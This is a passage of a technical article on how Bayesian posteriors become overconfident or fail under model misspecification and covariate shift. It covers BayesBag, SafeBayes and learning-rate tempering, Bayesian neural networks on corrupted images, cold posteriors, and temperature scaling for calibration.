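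Another possible explanation is that neighbouring sites evolve together, so the analysis counts the same evidence more than once. This should affect protein-coding genes most, but non-coding DNA produces more extreme posteriors, which counts against this explanation. The simulation shows that misspecification can produce spurious certainty, but it doesn't show how much of the certainty in published trees comes from misspecification.

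A committed Bayesian could blame the whole problem on the statistician for leaving out the true model. Adding a third model with a heads probability of 0.5 would solve the coin problem, because with 5,050 heads its likelihood is e^184 times that of B. For trees, the corresponding step is to allow several branches to split at the same moment. Biologists may find this implausible, the results then depend heavily on the prior given to such trees, and the model of DNA change is still wrong. Yang and Zhu reply that biologists have spent three decades refining these models, and that a method of inference is defective if it is extremely sensitive to the errors that remain.

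### Averaging over resampled data

BayesBag is a remedy that needs no better model. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, developed its theory, although biologists had tried the idea on trees in 2002. From a dataset of N examples, one draws M examples at random with replacement, computes the ordinary posterior, and repeats this about 100 times. The bagged posterior is the average:

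P*(model) = (1/B) Σ P(model | resampled dataset b),

where B is the number of resampled datasets.

For the coin with 5,050 heads, a resampled dataset of 10,000 tosses has on average 100 more heads than tails, with a standard deviation of 100. In nearly every resampled dataset, one model gets almost all the probability. Heads outnumber tails in about 84% of the datasets, which favours model B, so the bagged probability of model B is about 84%. With resampled datasets of 1,000 tosses, it is about 62%.

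Huggins and Miller proved that when M equals N and two models are equally wrong, each model's bagged probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in large samples. One of the two models therefore has a bagged probability above 99% in about 2% of datasets, whereas the ordinary posterior probability of one of them exceeds 99% in 91% of datasets of 10,000 tosses. If M grows more slowly than N but faster than √N, the bagged probability tends to one half. Huggins and Miller recommend setting M to N^0.95 by default, and to N^0.75 when the data are plentiful and the models are badly wrong.

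They also applied BayesBag to mitochondrial DNA from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus, using five models of molecular change. For each model, they listed the most probable trees that together hold 99% of the posterior, then measured how much probability the lists shared. With ordinary posteriors, the simplest model's list had no overlap with three of the others and 0.2% with the fourth. With BayesBag, every pair of lists overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. When they split the DNA in half and applied the same model to each half and to the whole, ordinary posteriors often had little or no overlap, while bagged posteriors usually overlapped by 21% to 56%.

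A method could achieve such overlaps by spreading its probability over a huge number of trees. To check for this, Huggins and Miller looked at the most flexible DNA model, whose ordinary posterior put 99% on just two trees. The bagged lists included both trees under every model except the one for amino acids. This makes it unlikely that BayesBag is just vague, but the analyses could still agree on a wrong tree. BayesBag also takes about 100 times as much computation and gives somewhat cautious answers when one model is correct, and its theory covers only independent observations.

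If the statistician allowed any probability between 0.4 and 0.6, instead of choosing between two isolated values, the posterior for the coin would settle near 0.5. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that statisticians are usually content with full Bayesian inference for continuous parameters, but that the distinction between discrete models and continuous parameters is hard to maintain because a continuous family can contain the discrete models as special cases.

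### A regression with too many perfect points

Grünwald and van Ommen found that continuous parameters do not prevent this problem. In their simplest example, a fair coin flip determines each data point's type. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise with mean zero and variance 1/20. On tails, x and y are both zero. The correct regression curve is therefore the flat line y = 0, and half the points lie exactly on it.

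The candidate models are polynomials of degree 0 to 50 with Gaussian noise. The prior gives substantial weight to the simplest one, the flat line. The models are wrong only in assuming equal noise at every x. The model closest to the truth in KL divergence is the flat line with a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 1/20 and zero. It makes the best predictions of any candidate, and its estimate of its own average error is correct.

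The posterior does not concentrate on the right curve. After 100 points, the average Bayesian curve passes correctly through the origin but is far from zero at most other inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen then trained the same models without the points at (0, 0), which made up half of the data, and the predictions were very good. The removed points had harmed the predictions even though they all lay on the right curve.

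Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment replaces the polynomials with 50 independent inputs, of which only four affect y. They plotted the squared error on new data against the sample size. If all points have equal noise, the error of ordinary Bayesian inference falls quickly to the best achievable level. If half the points have no noise, the posterior moves to models with more and more inputs as data arrive. In their graph, the squared error averaged over sample sizes up to 100 is then about three times the optimum, and it comes down only at much larger sample sizes.

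Doubling the number of available inputs to 100 delays the recovery further, but makes almost no difference when the noise is equal. This suggests that the posterior would never recover with infinitely many inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore call the behaviour inconsistency, but acknowledge that finite experiments cannot prove it. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

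### Mixtures that beat every single model

The explanation begins with how Bayes' rule scores a model of a given complexity. The probability that such a model assigns to a whole dataset is a product of predictions, each made from the points before it:

−log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ −log p(yᵢ | earlier points).

Each prediction is a posterior average, so a complex model wins if its averaged predictions have a low log loss (negative log-likelihood), even when every individual parameter setting in the average predicts poorly.

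Such an average can imitate the uneven noise that no single candidate allows. Take many curves that all pass through the origin but spread out elsewhere, each with very little noise of its own. Their mixture is narrow at the origin, where half of the data lie, and wide everywhere else. In the table, the curves have a noise standard deviation of 0.05, and the mixture has the same variance away from the origin as the best single model, 1/40. Its average curve is wrong there by 0.158, the square root of 1/40. (These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Grünwald and van Ommen describe.)

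| | Best single model | Mixture | One curve drawn from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss at the origin | −0.93 | −2.08 | −2.08 |
| Log loss elsewhere | 0.07 | 0.57 | 17.42 |
| Average log loss | −0.43 | −0.75 | 7.67 |
| Actual squared error | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.049 |
| Squared error implied by the model | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.0025 |

The mixture has a better log loss than the best single model because it gains more at the origin than it loses elsewhere. However, its squared error is 50% higher than that model's and nearly three times as large as its own variance implies. Grünwald and van Ommen likewise observed that ordinary Bayesian predictions in their experiment were both less accurate and overconfident.

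They call this hypercompression, because a code based on the mixture would store the data in fewer bits than one based on the best single model. If the model and the prior were correct, the mixture would beat the true setting by K or more units of log loss with probability at most e^−K. In one run the advantage reached about 30 units after 90 points, which would have a probability below one in ten trillion under a correct model.

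This also resolves an apparent contradiction with a theorem by Barron. He showed that, even if the model is wrong, the total log loss of Bayesian predictions exceeds that of the best single setting by only a small amount, which here grows like log n. For any single member of the family, a nearly optimal log loss implies a nearly optimal squared error. But a mixture of Gaussians is generally not a Gaussian with constant noise, so the mixture lies outside the family and the implication does not apply to it. Hypercompression could not occur if the family already contained all such mixtures.

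### Lowering the learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is a warm posterior, which they call the generalized posterior. It tempers the likelihood with a learning rate η below 1:

p(θ | data, η) ∝ p(θ) × Π p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)^η.

Setting η = 1 gives back Bayes' rule. (Bayesian neural networks often predict better with a cold posterior.)

To see why a small η helps, let q be the true density, let θ̃ be the best setting, and define a new density for every θ:

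q(x, y) × [p(y | x; θ) / p(y | x; θ̃)]^η.

If these densities all integrate to at most one, they form a valid model, with any missing probability assigned to an outcome that never occurs. At θ = θ̃ the bracket equals one, so this new model contains the truth. Applying ordinary Bayes' rule to it gives the generalized posterior, because q cancels. The usual guarantees for correct models then apply, and no mixture can have lower expected log loss than the best setting.

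The condition fails at η = 1 in the polynomial example. For a flat line with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the integral is 1.94 at η = 1 but 0.99 at η = 0.3. Candidates with less noise require an even smaller η. Lowering η also slows learning, because the posterior needs roughly 1/η times as much data to reach the same precision.

Nobody can compute the right η directly, because q is unknown. The SafeBayes algorithm chooses it by sequential prediction:

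1. Pick a grid of values. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 values, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each η, form the generalized posterior from the first i − 1 points.
3. Draw a parameter setting from this posterior, and compute the expected log loss of that single setting on point i.
4. Add up these losses over all the points, and choose the η with the lowest total.

The third step distinguishes SafeBayes from an ordinary Bayesian choice of η, which would score the mixture instead. In the table, the mixture scores −0.75 and looks better than the best model, while a single curve drawn from it scores 7.67. SafeBayes therefore penalises values of η for which the mixture scores well but the individual curves score badly.

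In the polynomial example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted very well. In the experiment with 50 inputs, it needed about twice as many points as with equal noise to reach a given squared error. This is close to the best possible, since half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

Other standard methods did worse. Grünwald and van Ommen tried choosing the number of inputs by cross-validation, which tests a model on points left out of its training, and by AIC and BIC, two common criteria that penalise complexity. All three had severe problems. Cross-validation worked well for choosing η when they scored the left-out points by squared error, but failed badly when they used log loss. SafeBayes is thus not the only way to find a good η, but the method must use a score that a mixture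 cannot improve by imitating uneven noise. A user who cares only about log loss has no reason to abandon ordinary Bayes.

With a fixed set of inputs, the average prediction of the generalized posterior equals that of ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, with a penalty of 1/η. A common Bayesian method, which picks the penalty that makes the data most probable, was the best method when the model was correct but failed when half the points were perfect.

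The example is extreme, and Grünwald and van Ommen themselves call their choice of data "evil". They found the same behaviour on a smaller scale when the easy points had a little noise and lay away from the origin, and they cite later work in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed ordinary Bayes on several real datasets. In this example, though, a plot of the residuals would show the uneven noise, and a model that let the noise vary with x would remove the cause.

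A lower learning rate helps less with the coin, because a fixed η only delays the false certainty. It shrinks each step of the log odds from 0.405 to 0.405η, but the spread of the log odds still grows with √n. With η = 0.1, 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses give odds of about 58 to 1. After a million tosses, an equally ordinary result of 1,000 more heads than tails again gives odds of 4 × 10^17 to 1.

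### Disagreement about the right η

Statisticians have proposed several ways to choose η, with different goals. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested four of them on misspecified regressions:

- SafeBayes, which minimises the sequential loss described above.
- A method by Holmes and Walker, which matches the information gained from the data to the gain one would expect if the model were correct.
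- A method by Lyddon and colleagues, which matches the posterior's spread in large samples to that of a bootstrap, a procedure based on reweighted data.
- A method by Syring and Martin, which uses resampled data to tune η until a 95% range for the parameters contains the best-fitting value about 95% of the time.

All four methods worked in some examples, but in others the model was too badly misspecified for any of them to work. Syring and Martin's method usually came closest to the stated coverage, which is unsurprising because it is the only one designed to achieve that coverage, and Martin helped to invent it. The comparison does not show that this method's η gives the best predictions.

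Even for coverage alone, a single η may not be enough. Suppose we fit a straight line to Grünwald and van Ommen's simplest data. In large samples, the posterior variance of the intercept is correct, because all the points help determine it and the model's noise variance matches their average. But only the noisy points determine the slope, and their noise variance is twice what the model assumes. A 95% range for the slope therefore contains the true value only 83% of the time. Correcting this requires η = 1/2 for the slope, while the intercept still requires η = 1.

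BayesBag can widen the two ranges by different amounts. Huggins and Miller (2023), in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, analysed its use for estimating parameters. When M equals N, the bagged variance is roughly the ordinary posterior variance plus the variance of the estimate between datasets. For a correct model the two parts are equal, so the total is twice the ordinary variance. Huggins and Miller turned this into a test for misspecification:

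mismatch = 1 − 2 × (ordinary variance) / (bagged variance).

A value near zero gives no sign of a problem, and a positive value means that the ordinary posterior is overconfident. In our example, the value is 0 for the intercept and 1/3 for the slope. The slope's bagged variance is three times the ordinary one, when twice would be enough, so BayesBag is conservative here. For the whale DNA, four of the five models had values between 0.23 and 0.84. The index was undefined for the fifth model, and an undefined index can itself be a sign of severe misspecification.

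McLatchie, Fong, Frazier and Knoblauch raise a different objection in later work on power posteriors, another name for generalized posteriors. They argue that changing η barely alters predictions when there is plenty of data. In a model with few parameters, this is because η changes the posterior's width but hardly moves its centre. If the model is a constant plus Gaussian noise, the predictive variance is the noise variance times 1 + 1/(ηn). With 1,000 points, this factor is 1.001 at η = 1 and 1.0025 at η = 0.4.

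This is consistent with the regression experiment, in which ordinary Bayes also recovers with enough data. It performs badly there when there are only a few points per candidate input, so it needs more data to recover when there are more inputs. A good η may therefore help a lot with 100 points and 50 inputs, but probably not with 100,000 points. Even with plentiful data, η matters for estimating how uncertain a parameter is, because it still scales the width of the posterior.

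### Inputs from outside the training distribution

Neither example tests a model on shifted inputs, because the coin has no inputs and Grünwald and van Ommen measured the regression's squared error on new points from the training distribution. If the perfect points disappeared from the new regression data, the noise variance would be 1/20 everywhere, but the model that SafeBayes is designed to find assumes 1/40. That model's 95% ranges would contain only 83% of the outcomes, although its curve would still be correct.

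Tempering helps even less when the curve is wrong. For the straight line fitted to y = x² between 0 and 1 with 100 training points, η = 0.4 reduces the error at x = 2 only from 26 standard deviations to 22. With 10,000 points it makes almost no difference. Reducing the error to two standard deviations with 100 points would require an η of about 0.0013, which makes the whole dataset count for less than a seventh of one observation. The predictive ranges between 0 and 1, where the line fits well, would then be three to six times too wide.

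## A Bayesian neural network tested on corrupted images

The posteriors of the coin and the regression can be computed directly, but a neural network has far too many weights for that, so researchers approximate its posterior. When a Bayesian network performs badly, it is hard to tell whether the cause is Bayesian inference or the approximation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) removed much of this doubt by using a great deal of computation to approximate the posterior unusually closely. Their Bayesian network was more accurate than an ordinary one on clean photographs, but much less accurate on some corrupted ones.

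### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), treats a setting of the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. In each round, the algorithm pushes the ball in a random direction and follows its frictionless motion in many small steps, computing the slope from the whole training set. Because the steps are finite, the ball's energy drifts slightly. The algorithm corrects for this by accepting the end point with probability min(1, e^−ΔE), where ΔE is the energy gained, and otherwise returning the ball to its starting point. In the long run, the ball visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. To reduce computation, other samplers estimate the slope from small batches of data and skip the acceptance test, which biases the result.

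For CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 steps, or roughly an hour on 512 of Google's TPU processors. The researchers ran three independent chains and kept 240 samples from each. In total, this took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network.

They then checked whether the chains agreed. For 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images, the pooled chains varied barely more than a single chain. Some individual weights differed much more between chains, and no test can rule out that every chain missed a large region of the posterior. Still, the chains made similar predictions, so a failure they all share is hard to attribute to the sampling.

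### Accuracy on clean and corrupted images

The network was a ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 20 layers. The table compares the Bayesian version with the same network trained in the ordinary way, which approximates the MAP solution, and with a deep ensemble of 50 such ordinary networks. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths.

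| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network (HMC) | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| MAP solution | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% |

The Bayesian network leads by six percentage points on clean images but trails the ensemble by six on corrupted ones. Some corruptions are far worse than average. At the strongest level of pixelation, where a person could still easily recognise the images, the Bayesian network classified 44% of them correctly and the MAP solution 69%.

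In a follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause. They repeated the comparison on handwritten digits (MNIST) with a small fully connected network.

| MNIST test images | MAP solution | Bayesian network (HMC) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
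| Scaling | 77.6% | 69.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |

The paper labels the clean column "CIFAR-10", but the figures match its other results for MNIST. When trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, a Bayesian convolutional network did nearly 20 points worse than the MAP version.

### Calibration

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the MAP network was very overconfident, while the Bayesian network's confidence was slightly below its accuracy. Yet on some test images, some of the Bayesian network's individual samples gave the correct class a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0. If 70 of 100 sampled networks assign a probability near 1 to cat and the other 30 assign a probability near 1 to dog, the average probability of cat is about 70%, so a mixture of overconfident networks can be well calibrated.

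On corrupted images, Izmailov and colleagues found that the Bayesian ResNet-20's ECE was sometimes better and sometimes worse than that of the other methods. At the highest corruption strength, its log-likelihood was on average slightly worse than MAP's. The follow-up paper used a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and the Bayesian version had better ECE and log-likelihood than MAP on average. Both were worse than MAP's under the strongest pixelation and impulse noise, and a deep ensemble did much better than the Bayesian network under strong corruption.

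The Bayesian network therefore failed most clearly in accuracy. Its confidence was also still useful for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from those in other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.881 against SVHN and 0.857 against CIFAR-100. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.853 in both cases.

### A pixel that is always black

Izmailov and colleagues traced the loss of accuracy to weights that have no effect on any training prediction. Each unit in the first layer of a fully connected network computes

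max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x's are pixel values. Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. If x₁ is such a pixel, w₁ is always multiplied by zero.

Their lemma describes what Bayes' rule does with a weight like this. Let w be the weight and let W be all the weights together. If the prior treats w as independent of the rest, then

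p(W | data) = p(w) × p(rest | data).

The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and the likelihood does not depend on w. So w keeps its prior distribution however many training images there are, and each sampled network has a random value for w. The MAP solution instead sets w to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for the usual Gaussian prior.

The difference appears when corruption makes the pixel brighter. Suppose 100 pixels are black in every training image, their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1, as in the MNIST experiments, and noise gives each pixel a random value with a standard deviation of 3. These pixels add nothing to the sum inside each first-layer unit of the MAP network, but in a sampled network they add a random amount with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 × 3 = 3. A unit whose sum is −1 on the clean digit should output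 zero, but with this random addition it outputs 0.76 on average.

Averaging over many samples does not remove the error, because the unit cuts off negative sums and keeps positive ones. Bayesian linear regression has no such cut-off, so the random contributions cancel. The average prediction equals MAP's, and only the predicted range widens, as it should.

Always-black pixels would be easy to remove, but the argument covers any linear dependence among the inputs. Suppose that every training input satisfies

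c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ = c₀.

If the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance, the posterior distribution of c₁w₁ + … + cₘwₘ − c₀b in each unit is the same as its prior, while its MAP estimate is zero. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in the training data, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. The difference affects the unit only when noise makes the pixels unequal.

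A convolutional layer applies the same small filter all over the image, so only dependencies within a patch of the filter's size matter. Shifting a digit sideways leaves such patches intact, while adding noise changes them. This agrees with the MNIST results, where the Bayesian networks performed best under shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing.

Izmailov and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly. When they added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, the fully connected Bayesian network lost accuracy, while MAP's accuracy hardly changed. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in small networks. Izmailov and colleagues expect the same mechanism in the ResNet-20, which was also most vulnerable to noise and blur, but HMC requires so much computation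 that they limited their own experiments to smaller models.

The mechanism should also hurt the Bayesian network when training data are scarce, because a few images leave many directions unconstrained. After training on 50 MNIST digits, the Bayesian network was 53.4% accurate and MAP was 66.4% accurate. With 1,000 digits, both were about 90% accurate.

### Two opposite failures of the posterior

In the misspecified coin and straight-line models, the posterior contracted onto a wrong answer. The neural network's family, by contrast, contains a good setting, since the MAP solution performs much better on the same corruptions. The network's posterior does not contract in some directions, so it includes many networks that fit the training images but respond at random to the corruption. More images of the same kind do not help, because they do not vary in those directions either.

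The symptoms also differ, in that the straight line's range at x = 2 is far too narrow, whereas the neural network's samples disagree on unfamiliar images, which tends to lower confidence, but averaging them also changes the answer. Comparing each Bayesian model with its MAP solution helps to distinguish the two failures, because the Bayesian and MAP predictions are equally wrong for the line, while the MAP network outperforms the Bayesian one.

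Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good representation of uncertainty should not make a network unsure about a clearly recognisable image. A Bayesian could object that the network is right to be unsure about a bright corner, having never seen one. Izmailov and colleagues' argument is still convincing as a criticism of the prior, because someone who believes that the corner of an image is irrelevant to the digit should not use a prior in which every corner pixel probably has some effect.

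### Priors based on the training inputs

They therefore proposed a prior, called EmpCov, that expresses this belief. It gives the first-layer weights of each unit the distribution

N(0, αΣ + εI),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance σ², the weights have prior variance ασ² + ε. For a pixel that is always black this is only ε, so its weight stays close to zero. For convolutional layers, Σ is the covariance of image patches. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

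For a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. On CIFAR-10, it made the Bayesian network competitive with a deep ensemble in accuracy, log-likelihood and ECE. MAP was still better on images with altered contrast. Heavier-tailed priors that do not depend on the inputs, such as Laplace and Student-t, did not solve the problem.

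EmpCov hardly helped the MNIST convolutional network with brightness and fog, which raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights. A large negative change can switch off the following units across the whole image. A second prior, SumFilter, favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. It greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions but did not help with Gaussian noise.

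Both priors assume that certain changes to an image are irrelevant, and this assumption can be wrong. In one test, ten added pixels revealed the correct class in every training image but not in the test images. These pixels varied a lot across the training images, so EmpCov allowed large weights on them. The fully connected network had an accuracy of 87.0% with EmpCov, compared with 90.8% with the Gaussian prior, and an average log-likelihood of −1.15, compared with −0.60.

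### The cold posterior effect

Researchers already had a different reason to doubt the usual Gaussian priors. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues sampled the posterior of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a method that needs less compute than HMC, and averaged the predictions of 27 networks. At T = 1, which gives the posterior from Bayes' rule, the average predicted worse than a single ordinary network. Cooling the posterior to below T = 1/10 improved accuracy, log-likelihood, Brier score and ECE, and the improvement held down to T = 1/10,000. A text classifier trained on IMDB film reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

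Earlier researchers had also used cold posteriors, in one case through a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1. Their checks suggested that the sampler was accurate. It agreed closely with HMC on small networks with artificial data, for which T = 1 is optimal by construction.

Data augmentation was the first explanation to receive strong support. Wenzel and colleagues had trained on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the CIFAR-10 images, as is usual for ordinary networks. Izmailov and colleagues reran the same code with and without these copies, and with each of two kinds of normalisation layer.

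| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling the posterior helps by about four points with data augmentation and hurts without it. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, credit Kapoor and others with the explanation that the usual way of implementing augmentation underweights each image and cooling corrects this.

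Data augmentation cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect, because the IMDB classifier did not use it. However, the IMDB result is less clear than it first appeared. With HMC, Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood on IMDB. They also ran Wenzel and colleagues' code with its default settings and measured 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with the 81% reported in the original paper.

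### Curated labels and overestimated noise

Laurence Aitchison offered another explanation in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*. Suppose an image enters a dataset only if S people independently give it the same label. If each would answer "cat" with probability p, all S do so with probability p^S. Raising the likelihood to the power S is the same as tempering it with T = 1/S, so a cold posterior may simply account for how people selected the images.

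Three experiments support the idea. On photographs of galaxies that volunteers had classified, cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three for the galaxies the volunteers agreed on most, but by only about 20% for a random selection. On CIFAR-10, adding random errors to the labels weakened the benefit of cooling and eventually reversed it. Cooling also helped much less when the network trained on about 50 people's labels for each image instead of one. This result was nearly guaranteed, since 50 labels strengthen the likelihood in much the same way as cooling. Aitchison accepts this, but argues that a Bayesian should use all the labels anyway.

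The main objection to the curation explanation is that CIFAR-10 is carefully curated with or without augmentation, yet the effect disappears without augmentation. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that it disappears on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In its simulations of curation, which used neural networks as the labellers, cooling helped only when the test images had gone through the same selection. Curation can therefore produce the effect, but it doesn't seem to explain the original CIFAR-10 result.

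In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue more generally that the usual priors imply more label noise than these datasets contain. They demonstrated this with Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method with an exact posterior, on data whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. T = 1 gave the best log-likelihood when the assumed standard deviation was also 0.1. A cold posterior was best when it was 1, and a warm one was best when it was 0.01.

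In this case, tempering leaves the predicted curve unchanged and multiplies the predictive variance by T. If the curve is accurate and the assumed noise standard deviation is ten times too large, the variance is about a hundred times too large, so the best T is about 0.01. The effect can therefore occur even when sampling is accurate. The correspondence is not exact for classification, but lowering T also reduces predictive uncertainty there. In a two-class example, the model's probability that a second label for the same input would differ from the first fell from 2% at T = 1 to about 0.4% at T = 0.01.

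### Poor priors and underfitting

Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior. When they drew ResNet-20 weights from it, a typical network assigned nearly all images to the same few classes. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, which was stronger in larger networks.

Noci and colleagues tested this suspicion by shrinking the dataset. The prior enters the posterior once, while every training example adds to the likelihood, so a poor prior should do more harm when there is less data. Without augmentation, cooling did not help on the full SVHN dataset, but it did help on random subsets, and the benefit grew as the number of images fell from 32,768 to 4,096. Curation would not explain this, since a random subset is as carefully labelled as the whole. They found that augmentation, simulated curation and small datasets could each produce the effect alone, and concluded that the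 effect probably has no single cause and no simple fix.

These causes all make the model fit its training data too loosely. Marek and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhang and others (not the group that studied density models) that whenever cooling helps, the posterior at T = 1 underfits. In their own experiments with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the posterior at T = 1 had low confidence whatever the scale of the Gaussian prior. A cold posterior could reach 99% confidence, even when samples from the prior averaged only about 10%.

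They tried to obtain the same benefit without departing from Bayes' rule. Their prior, DirClip, starts from a term that scores the class probabilities p₁, …, p_K that the network gives each training image:

(α − 1) Σ log pₖ, with α below 1.

This term is larger when the probabilities are closer to 0 and 1, so it favours confident networks. It can also grow without limit, which would make a valid posterior impossible, so DirClip caps it. With this prior, T = 1 performed nearly as well as a cold posterior. Cooling can thus stand in for a belief that the labels are reliable, but that belief needs justification. Aitchison found that cooling made predictions worse when enough of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong.

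### Cooling and corrupted images

Cooling might also fix the failure on corrupted images. If the whole posterior is tempered, a weight that keeps its prior distribution has a standard deviation proportional to √T. At T = 0.01, the weight for an always-black pixel therefore has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which keeps it much closer to zero, its MAP value. In an early test with noisy MNIST digits, Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 0.001 closed the gap between HMC and ordinary training.

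In fuller tests at T = 0.01, Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling improved accuracy under noise, as the mechanism predicts, but gave only a marginal overall gain on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and no significant average gain on corrupted MNIST digits. On MNIST, cooling lowered accuracy under the brightness and stripe corruptions.

The choice of prior may have limited the gain on CIFAR-10. The cold posterior used a prior variance of 1/3, while the ordinary one used 1/100. After cooling, an unconstrained weight had a standard deviation of about 0.058, compared with 0.1 in the ordinary posterior, which is much less than a tenfold reduction. A difference in priors cannot explain the MNIST result, because both posteriors used the same prior there.

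Cooling also narrows the distribution of every other weight, including those the data constrain, and on CIFAR-10 it significantly reduced accuracy on clean images. EmpCov narrows the distribution of the first-layer weights mainly in directions where the training images hardly vary. Warm tempering, which SafeBayes uses against misspecification, would make the problem worse by widening the distribution of the unconstrained weights.

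## Image classifiers on corrupted and real-world shifted data

The deep ensemble that beat the near-exact Bayesian network on corrupted photographs consisted of ordinary classifiers, which are usually overconfident even on clean images. But in 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet.

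### What made networks overconfident

Guo and colleagues changed one feature of a network at a time. Adding layers or filters to a ResNet raised its expected calibration error (ECE), although it could also reduce classification errors. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration even well past the point of best accuracy. By 2017, designers were building larger networks, using batch normalization and using less weight decay, all of which were associated with overconfidence in these tests.

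The training curves suggest why the network became overconfident. On CIFAR-100, the test error and the negative log-likelihood on test images both dropped when the learning rate fell after 250 passes through the data. The negative log-likelihood then rose, while the error fell further, from 29% to 27%. The network's probabilities were overfitting even as its classifications improved, so choosing the most accurate version would have meant choosing an overconfident one.

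### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling divides a trained network's scores by a number T. If the scores for the K classes are z₁, …, z_K, the corrected probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

Guo and colleagues choose the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on held-out images, which takes a fraction of a second. Setting the derivative to zero shows what this T achieves:

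average of Σ pₖzₖ = average score of the correct class,

where both averages run over the held-out images. An overconfident network expects the correct class to have a higher score than it really has, and raising T removes the difference.

Suppose that 100 held-out images all get the scores 4, 2 and 0 for three classes. The top class is correct for 70 of them, the second for 20 and the third for 10, so the average score of the correct class is 3.2. The fitted temperature is 1.89.

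| | Top class | Second class | Third class | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual frequency | 70% | 20% | 10% | – |
| Network's probabilities (T = 1) | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.943 |
| After scaling (T = 1.89) | 68.2% | 23.6% | 8.2% | 0.807 |

One number cannot match three frequencies exactly, but the gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 16.7 percentage points to 1.8.

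Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections generally did no better on images. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured in its bin, left the CIFAR-100 network with an ECE of 2.7%. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the scores, raised that network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. With 100 classes, matrix scaling must fit 10,100 parameters on 5,000 held-out images, so it overfits badly. A version with a separate factor for each class learned nearly equal factors, which suggests that the network's scores were mostly too large.

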